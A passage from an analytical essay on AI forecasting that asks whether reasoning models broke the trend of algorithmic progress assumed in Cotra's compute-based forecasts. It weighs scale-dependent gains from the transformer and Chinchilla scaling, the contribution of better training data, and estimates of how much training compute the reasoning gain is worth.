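The ten-year threshold is also very hard to meet in a fast-moving field. If progress runs at 3× a year, a single advance would have to bring a 59,000× gain. AI Impacts found no ten-year jump in the strength of chess programs from 1984 to 2018, or in image recognition when AlexNet appeared.

Finally, an advance can speed up progress without causing a large jump. Land speed records rose by 1.8 mph a year shortly before the first jet-propelled car and by 164 mph a year afterwards, yet no record was ten years ahead of the linear trend across all records. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds a similar change of pace around the arrival of reasoning models, and a criterion that requires a large jump would miss it.

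### Shift, slope and ceiling

Another approach is to plot capability against the logarithm of training compute, with one line for each method, and compare the lines' shapes. The new method's line can differ from the old one's in three ways.

In a parallel shift, the new line lies the same distance to the left at every point. Amodei's example is an improvement that lets a developer score 40% on a coding task for $5 million instead of $10 million, or 60% for $50 million instead of $100 million. The compute-equivalent gain is 2× at both scales, so one number describes the shift.

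If a new method's score rises more steeply with compute than the old method's, its gain grows with scale. Suppose the old method scores a + b log C and the new one scores a′ + b′ log C, where C is training compute. The gain is how many times more compute the old method needs to match the new one's score. Setting the two scores equal shows that the gain is proportional to C^(b′/b − 1), where C is the new method's compute. If the slopes b and b′ are equal, the gain is constant. Otherwise it varies with compute, and *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a function of compute.

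If the new method has a higher ceiling, the old method's line flattens out while the new method's keeps rising. Above the old ceiling, no amount of compute would let the old method match the new one, so the gain has no finite value.

### What a single yearly rate gets wrong

An example with invented numbers shows why it matters how a new method's advantage changes with scale. An old method scores 20 points with 10²² FLOP and gains 10 points with each tenfold increase in compute. To match a new method, the old one would need 3× as much compute at 10²² FLOP and 100× as much at 10²⁶ FLOP.

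| Training FLOP | Old method's score | New method's score | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | 20 | 25 | 3× |
| 10²⁴ | 40 | 52 | 17× |
| 10²⁶ | 60 | 80 | 100× |

Suppose every developer adopts the new method in year 0 and nobody invents anything else. The leading developer's compute grows tenfold a year, reaching 10²⁶ FLOP in year 4. Someone who compares its models with models built using the old method sees the gain rise from 3× to 100× over those four years. This increase of 2.4× a year looks like steady algorithmic progress.

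A forecaster now uses that rate to predict when a model will score 100, which would take 10³⁰ FLOP with the old method. The last row of the next table is for a small developer whose compute stays at 10²² FLOP.

| Question | Prediction at 2.4× a year | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Date of a score of 100 if compute keeps growing tenfold a year | year 5.4 | year 5.4 |
| The same, if growth slows to threefold after year 4 | year 6.3 | year 7.0 |
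| The same, if growth stops after year 4 | year 9.3 | never |
| Small developer's score in year 4 | 40 | 25 |

Forecasts based on the rate are accurate as long as compute keeps growing at the old pace, because the gain grows with it. When compute stops growing, the forecaster expects better algorithms to make up the difference, but the score stays at 80. The small developer got a single 3× improvement in year 0 and has had none since.

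Someone who measured the advance only at 10²² FLOP would make the opposite mistake. They would treat the 3× gain as constant and expect a score of 100 to take about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP, roughly 100 times the compute actually needed.

Gundlach and colleagues describe a real version of this problem, in which a series of modern transformers use the same algorithms and ever more compute. The models seem to become 63% more efficient each year when compared with LSTMs, the language networks that transformers replaced, but don't improve at all when compared with standard transformers. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats such advances as weak evidence against inferring future algorithmic progress from past progress.

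### The shape of the reasoning gain

The best evidence on reasoning comes from small models. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, pretrained language models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human chess games, then trained them on chess puzzles with reinforcement learning. Over the range they tested, each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute added a roughly fixed number of points. This gain was larger for models pretrained on more data. They found the same pattern in a billion-parameter model trained on maths.

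This suggests a steeper slope, because reasoning training helps more when the pretrained model is better. But the result depends on the scoring method. When Shen and colleagues gave the larger models 16 attempts at each puzzle and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded, reinforcement learning barely helped. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) also finds that bigger models learn more efficiently from reinforcement learning, but that this advantage levels off as models grow.

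Ceilings are harder to measure. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted an S-shaped curve to a model's success rate R on maths problems:

**R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)**

Here C is reinforcement learning compute, R₀ is the starting success rate, A is the ceiling, B is the steepness, and C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain. Some technical choices mainly affected how quickly the model approached the ceiling, while others changed the ceiling. For example, more precise arithmetic in the network's last layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Some methods that did better in small runs did worse in large ones.

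These curves show that training recipes have different ceilings, but they leave out pretraining compute, so they don't show whether reasoning training has a higher ceiling than pretraining alone. The plateau also tends to appear only late in training. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that fitted curves predicted maths results reliably up to about twice the compute used for the fit, and coding and planning results less well. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) found that in the computer game Craftax, no single straight line on a logarithmic scale described the best use of compute throughout training.

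The reasoning gain probably has a steeper slope when models get one attempt per problem, but most of the evidence comes from models far smaller than the leading ones. The transformer also had a steeper slope than LSTMs in small-scale experiments.

### Out of reach for the old method

Feasibility is a stricter criterion, close to Cotra's "breakthrough" category. An advance counts as a paradigm break if the old method could not have produced the same result at any scale anyone could afford. To test this, researchers extend the old method's scaling curve to the new result, estimate the cost of the training run that would be needed, and check whether enough data exist for it.

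o1's exam results probably fail this test. If the reasoning gain was worth about ten times the pretraining compute, a developer could have paid for the larger run instead, and OpenAI did pay for one of that size with GPT-4.5. The match isn't perfect, because o1 beat GPT-4.5 on AidanBench, a test of creative answers to open-ended questions, despite probably using less training compute.

The comparison becomes doubtful for much larger gains. Epoch AI notes that there isn't enough data for a pretraining run many orders of magnitude larger than Grok 4's. Developers could generate synthetic data, but this would probably change the curve researchers were trying to extend.

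The METR tasks that earlier models couldn't do with any amount of inference compute don't settle the matter either. Longer thinking wouldn't have been enough for those models, but a much larger pretrained model might have done the tasks. The chess experiments are also ambiguous. On hard puzzles, reinforcement learning sometimes raised a correct move from below 5% probability into the model's top three. The model before reinforcement learning would therefore sometimes have found such a move, given enough attempts and a way to recognise the right answer.

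This criterion's main weakness is that it relies on extrapolating far beyond any real training run. The result also changes as computation gets cheaper. Reasoning models' early exam results don't meet the criterion, and it is unclear whether their later results on longer tasks do. The transformer doesn't clearly meet it, because LSTMs kept improving with more compute throughout the measured range.

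### A new input to measure

Amodei's use of "paradigm" suggests asking whether forecasters now have to track a resource they used to leave out. Researchers can test this by holding the old inputs fixed, varying the new one, and seeing whether capability changes much.

Inference compute clearly passes. Epoch AI's *The promise of reasoning models* says that models like the original GPT-4 made poor use of extra thinking time, so earlier forecasters lost little accuracy by ignoring it. o1 did much better when given more time, without further training.

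Reinforcement learning compute passes too, at least for now. Khatri and colleagues put the reinforcement learning compute for DeepSeek's R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, at 3.75% of its pretraining compute, so this stage adds little to total training compute. Adding up the FLOP from both stages also hides how much less a model can learn per hour from reinforcement learning than from pretraining. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) puts that gap at a factor of at least 1,000.

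Scaling a new input can still improve performance along a familiar kind of curve. In a 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei said that scaling reinforcement learning was "actually just the same" as scaling pretraining, because scores rise with the logarithm of training time. Scaling reinforcement learning could still count as a new paradigm in his sense.

This criterion is too easy to meet. Human feedback and expert-written data were also new inputs, and no one would rebuild a forecast for each of them. A new input matters only if it has a large effect and doesn't grow in proportion to the old ones. Inference compute almost certainly meets that standard. Reinforcement learning compute met it in 2024, but may stop meeting it once its share of training budgets stabilizes. The transformer needed no new input, since it used the same kinds of text and compute as earlier networks.

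### Would experts have called it a variant?

An advance is a break in the foreseeability sense if experts would not have recognised it beforehand as a version of methods they already knew. The best test would be to ask them in advance, but usually we have to look for earlier descriptions and working examples of it instead.

Reasoning training has several precedents. Cotra sketched much of the method in 2020. As Shen and colleagues note, DeepMind's AlphaGo first imitated human games and then learned from experience, much as a reasoning model starts from human text. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* says that Amodei's basic model of scaling has not changed since 2017, though this is weaker evidence because it comes from a later account.

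Hindsight makes this test unreliable, since people can find a precursor for almost any invention. Experts may also foresee a method without foreseeing when it will work or how well. Reasoning training was probably a variant of known methods, but we have too few records of what experts expected in 2020 to be confident. The transformer would probably count as a variant too, because translation systems already used attention, its central mechanism.

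### No common measure

The historian of science Thomas Kuhn popularised the word "paradigm" in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). He argued that rival paradigms can lack a common measure because their supporters disagree about which problems matter and what counts as solving them. For two AI methods, the test is whether both attempt any tasks that their supporters agree are a fair comparison.

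*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* comes closest to applying this idea to reasoning models. It groups long reasoning, and the training that makes it possible, with tools and the ability to handle images as changes that are "not really quantifiable as 'efficiency'". Epoch AI's benchmarks give this some support. Reasoning helped a lot with competition maths but hardly at all with guessing where a photo was taken, so no single multiplier covers both.

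Reasoning models are not a break in Kuhn's sense, because they can be compared with earlier models on common measures, even if those measures disagree. GPT-4o and o1 can take the same exam, and both sides accept that o1 did better. The transformer is not a break in this sense either, since researchers compare it with LSTMs by how well each predicts the same text. Almost any two AI systems can take the same test, so this criterion would rarely identify a break. Whether the test is fair is also partly a matter of opinion.

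### Which criteria change the arithmetic

| Does the advance count as a break by... | Reasoning models | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Size | No | No |
| Shape | Probably, through a steeper slope | Yes, through a steeper slope |
| Feasibility | Not on early exams, unclear on later tasks | Not clearly |
| New inputs | Yes | No |
| Foreseeability | Probably not | Probably not |
| Lack of a common measure | No | No |

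So people can agree about what reasoning models did and still disagree about whether they broke the paradigm. For a compute-anchored forecast, the only criteria that matter are shape, feasibility and inputs, because they change the calculation.

A large gain can move the forecast date a long way without changing how the date is calculated. A parallel shift worth a factor of a million would equal more than twelve years of progress at 3× a year, but Cotra could include it by dividing her training requirement by a million. Whether the gain was foreseeable matters mostly for judging the forecaster. It affects the numbers only through Cotra's allowance for methods that experts would have found within a few years. The calculation would be impossible if the old and new methods had no common measure at all, but reasoning models don't present that problem.

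An advance passes the feasibility test if no affordable run of the old method would have worked. Forecasters can't model such an advance as a reduction in the old training requirement, so they need a new estimate based on the new method. If the advance adds a new input, the requirement needs another condition, such as an inference budget.

A steeper slope makes algorithmic progress depend on compute as well as on the date. Cotra treated algorithmic progress and compute growth as separate trends, so in her model algorithms improve at the same rate whether or not training runs keep growing. If much of the gain comes from methods that work better at larger scales, slower growth in spending delays transformative AI by reducing both the compute available and the gains developers get from their algorithms.

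## Whether past breakthroughs are already in the measured trend

The usual estimate of algorithmic progress in language models, about 3× a year, covers 2012 to 2023, so it includes the switch to the transformer. Defenders of Cotra's framework can therefore argue that the trend already contains large jumps and that reasoning training was just the next one. This argument would be good if breakthroughs had arrived regularly and each had supplied a few years of progress. But the most detailed experiments suggest that most of the measured progress came from two changes whose benefits grew as developers used more compute.

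### What the measurements include

Cotra relied on *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020), which found that matching AlexNet took 44 times less compute in 2019 than in 2012. The saving came partly from showing the network each image fewer times and partly from doing less computation per image. The result also depends on how efficiently AlexNet's developers trained it. If they had stopped after 62 passes through the images, the measured gain would have been a factor of 30.

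The study's baseline is AlexNet, the breakthrough that made deep learning the standard approach to image recognition, so the measured gain excludes AlexNet's own advantage over earlier methods. The accuracy target was also easy to reach, as Alexander argued. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, found that the compute needed for 60% accuracy halved every 7.7 months, while the compute needed for 88% accuracy halved every three weeks. Halving every three weeks would mean about a 250,000-fold improvement in a year, so that rate probably reflects a few networks released close together rather than a lasting trend.

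Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, didn't choose a single target. They collected results from about 230 language models and compared them by loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token in a text. They then fitted a formula of this form:

**Loss = A / (N × e^(at))^α + B / (D × e^(bt))^β**

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and t is time in years. The exponential terms make each parameter and each token count for more as time passes. The fit attributes improvement to larger models, more data and the passage of time, and the part due to time is the estimate of algorithmic progress. By this estimate, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. From 2014 to 2023 the trend compounds to a gain of about 22,000×, although no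 comparison in the data shows a gain of even 10,000×.

This period includes the transformer, introduced in 2017, and Chinchilla scaling, a 2022 correction to how developers divide compute between larger models and more data. But the study deliberately leaves out everything developers do after pretraining, including fine-tuning and getting models to reason step by step. The 3× rate therefore doesn't measure gains like those from reasoning training, although they may be as large as the jumps in the trend.

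To estimate how much the transformer contributed, Ho and colleagues added a fixed percentage reduction in loss for transformers to the formula. They found that the transformer was equivalent to using 7.2× as much compute, with an interval of 3.3× to 45.7×. That is about a fifth of the total gain, counted in orders of magnitude, or nearly two years of progress. These figures support the defenders, because if reasoning training was equivalent to using roughly ten times the compute, it was about as big as a jump already included in the trend.

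The formula assumes that progress compounds at a constant rate, so it would show a smooth curve even if progress came in a few large jumps. The researchers checked this by letting the rate change once, at the start of a chosen year. They found much faster progress after the start of 2017 than before. Placing the change in other years made little difference, but the data were too sparse to rule out smaller changes. Versions of the formula in which the benefit of scale changed over time fitted nearly as well as the main one.

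### When compute and algorithms rise together

Economists estimate technological progress in a similar way, as the growth in output that extra labour and capital don't explain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) uses an extreme example to show how this can mislead when applied to AI. Suppose that capability depends on the quality of algorithms, A, and training compute, T, like this:

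**Capability = min(A, T) × T**

If A is larger than T, capability equals T². A researcher who divides capability by compute gets T and concludes that algorithms are improving as fast as compute. If compute stops growing, measured progress stops too, even if researchers keep inventing better algorithms.

Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, raises a different problem with the 2024 formula, which assumes that every developer has equally good algorithms in any given year. Some developers are ahead of others, and this may affect how much data they use. A company with better algorithms might need only a modest dataset to match a rival that uses an enormous one. Extra data then seems to achieve little, and the formula overestimates how much algorithms contributed to progress over the years.

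The fitted numbers are consistent with this. The exponent β, which describes how quickly loss falls as data grows, is about 0.37 in experiments that hold algorithms fixed but about 0.04 in the 2024 fit. The estimated growth rate is inversely proportional to β, so as a first correction, using 0.37 would make estimated algorithmic progress about nine times slower. Applying this correction to the whole 3× annual rate would reduce it to about 1.13×.

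Whitfill doesn't rely heavily on this correction, because the studies differ in other ways too. The bias could also be in the opposite direction if the companies with the most data have the best algorithms. In his simulations, a true rate of 45% a year appeared as 93% with the bias in one direction and 16.5% with it in the other. Anson Ho, a lead author of the 2024 study, nevertheless called the objection potentially devastating in an essay for Epoch AI.

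Whitfill suggests running experiments that randomly assign algorithms or amounts of compute. Another possible solution is to look for cases where something outside the developers' control changed how much compute they used but not how good their algorithms were.

### Retraining the old networks

In 2025, Gundlach and colleagues ran experiments in which they controlled the algorithms and the amount of compute. They first tried to explain the 22,000× gain by adding up individual inventions. Starting with a small modern transformer, they replaced one component at a time with an older version and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. With an older activation function, the simple operation a network applies between layers, the model needed 1.17× as much compute. It needed 1.44× as much with an older way of representing word order, and less than 1.05× as much with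 older schedules for adjusting the speed of learning.

All the inventions the researchers tested came to less than 10× combined, and others they found in the literature added less than another 10×. The gains also overlapped, so four changes that should have given about 3.5× together gave only 1.33×. The researchers compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might run worse than it did in a Model T because the other parts don't suit it.

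That left most of the 22,000× unexplained, so they trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes, up to about 30 million parameters. With 10¹⁵ FLOP, a transformer did as well as an LSTM trained with 6.3 times as much compute. With 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, the advantage was 26×. (A later revision of the paper puts the first figure at 7.9×.) The revised paper fits these curves, where C is training compute and 1.9 is the loss that no model can avoid:

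**Transformer: Loss = 1.9 + 86.2 × C^(−0.093)**

**LSTM: Loss = 1.9 + 39.7 × C^(−0.067)**

Setting the losses equal shows that the transformer's advantage grows in proportion to C^0.39, because the ratio of the exponents, 0.093/0.067, is 1.39. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore multiplies the advantage by about 2.4. A 2017-style transformer has an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern transformer's 0.093, so later improvements to the design mostly gave the same benefit at every scale.

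Chinchilla scaling also matters more in larger runs. In 2020, OpenAI researchers advised developers to put most of any extra compute into larger models. The Chinchilla study found that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. Gundlach and colleagues calculated that the two recipes perform about equally well at the scales OpenAI had studied, but Chinchilla's is nearly 10× as efficient in the largest runs they considered.

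Extending these results to the largest training runs gives the following totals.

| Extrapolation | Total gain | Share from the transformer and Chinchilla scaling |
|---|---|---|
| To 2023, original paper | 6,930× | 89% |
| To 2023, revised paper | 3,360× | 88% |
| To 2025, original paper | 21,400× | 91% |

The shares are measured in orders of magnitude. In the 2025 row, the transformer accounts for 846× and Chinchilla scaling for nearly 10×, which leaves about 2.5× for everything else. The 846× is more than a hundred times the advantage that the 2024 study estimated for the transformer. That study treated the advantage as nearly constant, so any further benefit at larger scales had to appear in its formula as an effect of time or compute.

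This argument's weakness is that it extrapolates from experiments of at most about 10¹⁸ FLOP to the 2025 total, which applies to runs of about 2 × 10²³ FLOP, more than five orders of magnitude larger. In the revised paper, making the difference between the LSTM and transformer exponents 25% smaller or larger changes the 2023 total to 485× or 35,860×. Nobody has trained an LSTM anywhere near the size of a modern language model, and developers would probably have improved LSTMs if the transformer hadn't replaced them. The exact total is therefore very uncertain, but the two scale-dependent changes still account for most of the progress in all these variations.

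Forethought uses the original results to estimate how much algorithms would have improved without larger training runs. At a constant 10¹⁸ FLOP, efficiency rose 155-fold from 2017 to 2025, doubling about every 13 months. For developers whose compute grew with the largest runs, it rose 21,400-fold, doubling about every seven months. Almost all of the 155-fold gain came from the transformer, so progress at that scale has been much slower since its introduction.

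The experiments may even understate the importance of scale. Gundlach and colleagues assume that mixture of experts gives a constant gain of 2×. Forethought cites one study that found a gain of 7× at 10²² FLOP and another that found 20× at 10²⁰ FLOP. The two studies disagree about the size of the gain, but both found that it increases with compute.

### How much comes from better data?

Loss on a fixed set of texts is a poor measure of one important kind of progress, better training data. A developer who adds carefully written maths problems to the training data may make a model much better at maths without making it better at predicting Wikipedia. A co-author of the LSTM study similarly said in an online discussion that the study's results concern loss and don't show what drove improvements in capability.

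Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, thinks that data drove most past breakthroughs. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, he compares Meta's Llama 2 with Alibaba's later Qwen3. He says their architectures and training methods are almost identical, but Qwen3 performs far better because its developers used much more data that closely matched the tasks people test. He suggested testing his view by training old and new model designs on old and new datasets.

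Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, did almost exactly this. They combined model designs and public datasets from 2019 to 2025, trained models with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Over the six years, better data had the same effect as using 12.0× as much compute, and better model designs had the same effect as using 3.7× as much. Together they improved efficiency by 1.57× a year, or about 15× overall. That is well below the 44× from multiplying the separate gains, so the improvements probably overlapped.

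This is good evidence for Millidge's claim about small models, but the balance may be different for the largest ones. Patel and Han note that small models have little capacity to waste on poor text, whereas a large model may do better with more text of lower average quality. They also argue that many design improvements matter mainly because they keep very large training runs from failing, a benefit their experiment couldn't measure. The experiment also left out synthetic data and new material from human experts, so better data could matter more than they found.

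Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who says he has no experience training language models, reaches a similar conclusion about algorithms. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, he estimates that improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018, apart from the transformer and Chinchilla scaling, have been worth less than 10×, or about 30% a year. He treats improvements that make better use of particular hardware separately. These can be large, but they are limited because a chip can't run at more than 100% of its capacity.

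As a check, Byrnes considers nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 and cost $73 to train. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 seven years earlier, so the cost fell about 600-fold. He roughly attributes 6× to cheaper hardware, 5× to better learning algorithms, 2.5× to better use of hardware, and 8× to better data. Excluding cheaper hardware, the improvement is about 1.9× a year. The individual factors are guesses, but they show how a large total can come from several kinds of progress with different limits.

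Cotra's forecast counts better data as algorithmic progress, but whether the trend will last depends partly on how much of it came from better data. Most of the datasets that Patel and Han tested are selections from the same archive of web pages, and developers can improve a selection only so far.

### Why newer estimates are higher

Estimates based on benchmarks and recent models are mostly well above 3× a year.

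| Estimate | Period | How it compares models | Yearly gain | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | 2012–2019 | Accuracy on images | 1.7× | – |
| Ho and colleagues | 2012–2023 | Loss on fixed texts | 3× | 1.5× to 64× |
| Gundlach and colleagues, revised | 2012–2023 | Loss, extrapolated | 2.1× | 1.8× to 2.6× |
| Patel and Han | 2019–2025 | Ten easy benchmarks | 1.6× | 1.5× to 1.65× |
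| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | up to 2025 | 38 benchmarks combined | 6× | 1× to 50× |
| MIRI | 2023–2025 | Ten benchmarks combined | 16× to 60× | – |
| Anson Ho's best guess | 2026 | Overall capability | 10× | 2× to 50× |

The range for the 2024 study comes from a later recalculation with updated data and is much wider than the published range. The range for Gundlach and colleagues covers only the 25% change in the difference between exponents.

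*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts 179 models on a single capability scale, which allows comparisons between models that were never tested on the same benchmarks. It assumes that capability equals k × log(compute) + b, where b represents the quality of the algorithms and data. It estimates k from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because models within each generation differ in size but share a training recipe. The average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 and taking the exponential gives a gain of about 6× a year.

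The result is very sensitive to k, which measures how useful compute is. If k is half the assumed value, the yearly gain rises from 6× to 6 squared, or 36×. Using only Llama 2 gives about 4× a year, and using only Llama 3.1 gives about 20×. The calculation also assumes that better algorithms help equally at every scale, which the researchers say they didn't have enough data to test.

MIRI's faster rate doesn't depend on a formula for how compute affects capability, but each of its lines may be fitted to only a few models. Epoch AI gives the example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold gain every month would compound to a gain of more than 200 million× in a year. MIRI expected a 20× gain over the following year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×.

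Distillation can also raise a catch-up estimate. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of the abilities of the larger model it imitated with about 3% of the training compute, not counting the compute spent on the larger model. Some studies try to exclude distilled models and still find rapid progress, so distillation can't explain all of it.

In the Epoch AI essay, Ho's best guess is that algorithmic progress is about 10× a year when all stages of training count, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. He says this estimate might change from day to day. One reason to doubt it is that 10× a year implies a million-fold gain between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years later. The two models don't look different enough to explain a gain that large. Ho thinks better data and scale-dependent algorithms both contribute, but he isn't convinced that they explain the full million-fold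 gain. Scale-dependence also does little to explain why models improved so much in 2025, when training compute grew slowly.

The Rosetta Stone and MIRI studies both include reasoning models, so the jump from reasoning training helped produce the higher rates they found. Those rates therefore don't show that reasoning training was on trend. Only an older rate, such as 3×, can fairly test whether it was.

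### Is another breakthrough due?

Defenders are right that the older trend depends on breakthroughs. Small improvements to the transformer explain very little of it, so anyone who extrapolated 3× a year was in effect relying on large advances. But two such advances in eleven years provide almost no evidence about when to expect another. If they arrive at random at a constant average rate, two in eleven years is compatible with an average gap of anywhere from 1.5 to 45 years.

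Treating reasoning training as a continuation of the trend also has a problem. The transformer's advantage over LSTMs keeps growing as training runs get larger, even without new inventions. A new breakthrough would add to this growth rather than sustain it, so progress should have risen above the old rate.

The choice of baseline matters for Cotra's forecast too. She started from the algorithms of 2020, which already included the transformer, so its advantage over the LSTM can't also reduce the compute required after that. Excluding that advantage leaves about 25× of the 21,400×. If developers achieved all 25× between 2020 and 2025, algorithms improved about 1.9× a year. At that rate, with no limit on total improvement, the medium-horizon crossing comes in about 2037, compared with 2032 at 3× a year.

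But the 1.9× rate excludes gains from better data. If data added another 1.5× a year, as in Patel and Han's small models, the total would be close to 3× again. The defenders' rate may therefore be roughly right for Cotra's purposes, even though much of the progress in the study behind it happened before her starting point.

Progress after 2017 is also a difficulty for critics. A method whose advantage grows with compute arrived that year, but a constant yearly rate still seemed to describe progress for years afterwards because compute kept growing. If reasoning training also helps larger models more, forecasters could account for it with a higher yearly rate for as long as training runs keep growing. Forethought thinks the benefit of reasoning training probably does depend on scale, but found no conclusive evidence.

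The defenders' best reply is that larger training runs make breakthroughs easier to find. Byrnes points out that the mistake corrected by Chinchilla scaling made little difference until training runs became very large, and that researchers noticed the mistake fairly soon after that. Epoch AI suggests that reasoning training would have been a waste of time on a model as small as GPT-2. If this pattern is general, forecasters should expect breakthroughs after a certain increase in compute rather than a certain number of years, so slower growth in training runs would delay the next one.

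## How much training compute the reasoning gain is worth

The tenfold figure usually given for reasoning training comes from a short study that Anson Ho and Arden Berg published at Epoch AI in August 2025. They expressed the improvement as a compute-equivalent gain, which a forecaster can use directly in Cotra's calculation. But their estimate covers only the first generation of reasoning models and is accurate to about an order of magnitude at best.

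### From test scores to compute

Ho and Berg collected the training compute and benchmark score of each model in a single family, such as OpenAI's GPT series, and fitted a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, to show how scores rise with compute. Then they took a reasoning model and the ordinary model it was probably built from. They used the curve to estimate how much training compute an ordinary model would need to match the reasoning model's score, and divided that by the ordinary model's actual training compute to get the gain.

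In a simple sigmoid, S is the share of questions a model gets right, x is the base-10 logarithm of its training compute, m is the value of x at which it gets half of them right, and k is the steepness of the curve:

**S = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(x − m)))**

If R is the reasoning model's score and B is the ordinary model's, solving for x at both scores gives the gain:

**log₁₀(gain) = [ln(R / (1 − R)) − ln(B / (1 − B))] / k**

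Suppose that the ordinary model scores 50% and k is 1.1. A reasoning model that scores 75% has a gain of 10×, and one that scores 90% has a gain of 100×. The last 15 points add the same factor of 10 as the first 25 because the curve flattens near the top. The gain also depends heavily on the steepness, k. If the data would fit any k between 0.8 and 1.5, the 75% score is compatible with gains from 5× to 24×.

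Based on real GPQA Diamond scores, o1's gain over GPT-4o was equivalent to about a 9× increase in training compute. Estimates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet over Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranged from 1× to 100× depending on the benchmark and thinking budget, with a central value of around 10×. With the largest thinking budget, the gain on olympiad qualifier problems was four times the gain on GPQA Diamond. Epoch AI could use only these two model families. Qwen, DeepSeek and Grok had too few models to fit a curve, Llama had no clear reasoning model, and there were no good compute estimates for Gemini.

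Claude 3.7 Sonnet can run with extended thinking on or off, which let Ho and Berg split its gain in two. They divided the gain with extended thinking by the gain without it, and found that reasoning training and longer thinking contributed about equally. Since gains multiply, an even split of 10× means roughly 3.2× from each, not 5×. (Ord gives training a smaller share, because the model writes longer answers even with extended thinking off.)

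Reasoning models do no better than ordinary models on some tasks. Epoch AI compared the average scores of reasoning models and their ordinary counterparts on every benchmark where it had both. The reasoning models did essentially no better on about a tenth of the benchmarks and scored more than five percentage points higher on most of the rest. Scores on a fiction-writing benchmark barely changed, and OpenAI reportedly found little improvement from o1-preview in personal writing and editing. The compute-equivalent gain for such tasks is about 1×, or below 1× if the reasoning model does worse.

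### What could push the figure up or down

The gain varies with the thinking budget, even for one model on one test. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote 10 to 20 times as many tokens with extended thinking, and larger budgets tended to produce larger gains.

The pairs of models are partly guesswork. OpenAI hasn't said which model o1 started from. Epoch AI's opening comparison uses the November 2024 version of GPT-4o, but o1-preview came out that September and can't have started from it. o3 may have started from GPT-4.1 instead. For Claude, Ho and Berg relied on Anthropic's statement that the newer model, without extended thinking, is an upgraded version of the older one. If a reasoning model had a better starting point than its assumed counterpart, or better non-reasoning data, the method overstates the gain from reasoning training.

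Another problem biases the estimate downwards. Later models in a family usually have better algorithms as well as more compute, so the fitted curve overstates how much compute alone improves scores. Suppose a family gains 40 points while its compute grows 100-fold, and better algorithms over the same period are worth another factor of 10. The fitted curve rises 20 points for each tenfold increase in compute, but with fixed algorithms it would rise only about 13. A 20-point gain from reasoning then appears equivalent to 10× more training compute, when it is really worth about 32×.

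Counting the compute used for reasoning training would make little difference. Epoch AI thinks it added less than 20% to these models' compute, so a 10× gain would still be at least 8.3×. Test questions that leaked into the training data could matter more, but nobody knows how much. Ho and Berg call the estimates highly uncertain but still fairly strong evidence of a very large improvement on some benchmarks, which seems right. The estimates could be too high or too low, and a true value of 3× or 30× would not be surprising.

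### An experiment with known starting models

*Scale or Reason?* (Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues, 2025) avoids guessing which models to compare by training matched pairs. A large model, Qwen3-235B, answered the same prompts twice, once with its reasoning mode on and once with it off. Each pair started from the same small Qwen2.5 model, with one copy trained on the reasoning answers and the other on the non-reasoning answers.

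Boizard and colleagues didn't calculate gains in pretraining compute, but their scores allow a rough estimate. If all the small models saw the same amount of pretraining data, pretraining compute is proportional to the number of parameters. The table gives estimates of how large an ordinary model would have to be to match the reasoning model with 3 billion parameters. These estimates are interpolated between the sizes tested or, for open-ended maths, extrapolated slightly beyond them.

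| Type of task | 3B ordinary | 3B reasoning | 14B ordinary | Implied gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended maths | 39.9 | 55.4 | 53.6 | about 5× |
| Open-ended general | 52.2 | 64.7 | 66.1 | about 4× |
| Multiple-choice maths | 60.3 | 70.9 | 76.2 | about 3.5× |
| Multiple-choice general | 72.0 | 75.6 | 82.3 | about 1.5× |

These gains are smaller than Epoch AI's central figure but within its range, and they vary with the task in the same way. They also vary with model size. Learning to reason lowered the smallest model's score on general multiple-choice questions from 49.6 to 43.5. That model has half a billion parameters.

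Boizard and colleagues' own conclusion seems less favourable to reasoning. When they compared models at equal compute, most of the advantage disappeared, and a larger ordinary model was usually the better use of compute. On open-ended maths, an ordinary model with 7 billion parameters did about as well as a reasoning model with 1.5 billion and took 1.6 times less compute to train. Reasoning came out ahead only on open-ended tasks, in models with at least 7 billion parameters. But their compute totals cover fine-tuning and inference and leave out pretraining. That is reasonable for a company that downloads a finished model for free. Cotra was forecasting the compute needed to produce the model, which includes the larger model's extra pretraining.

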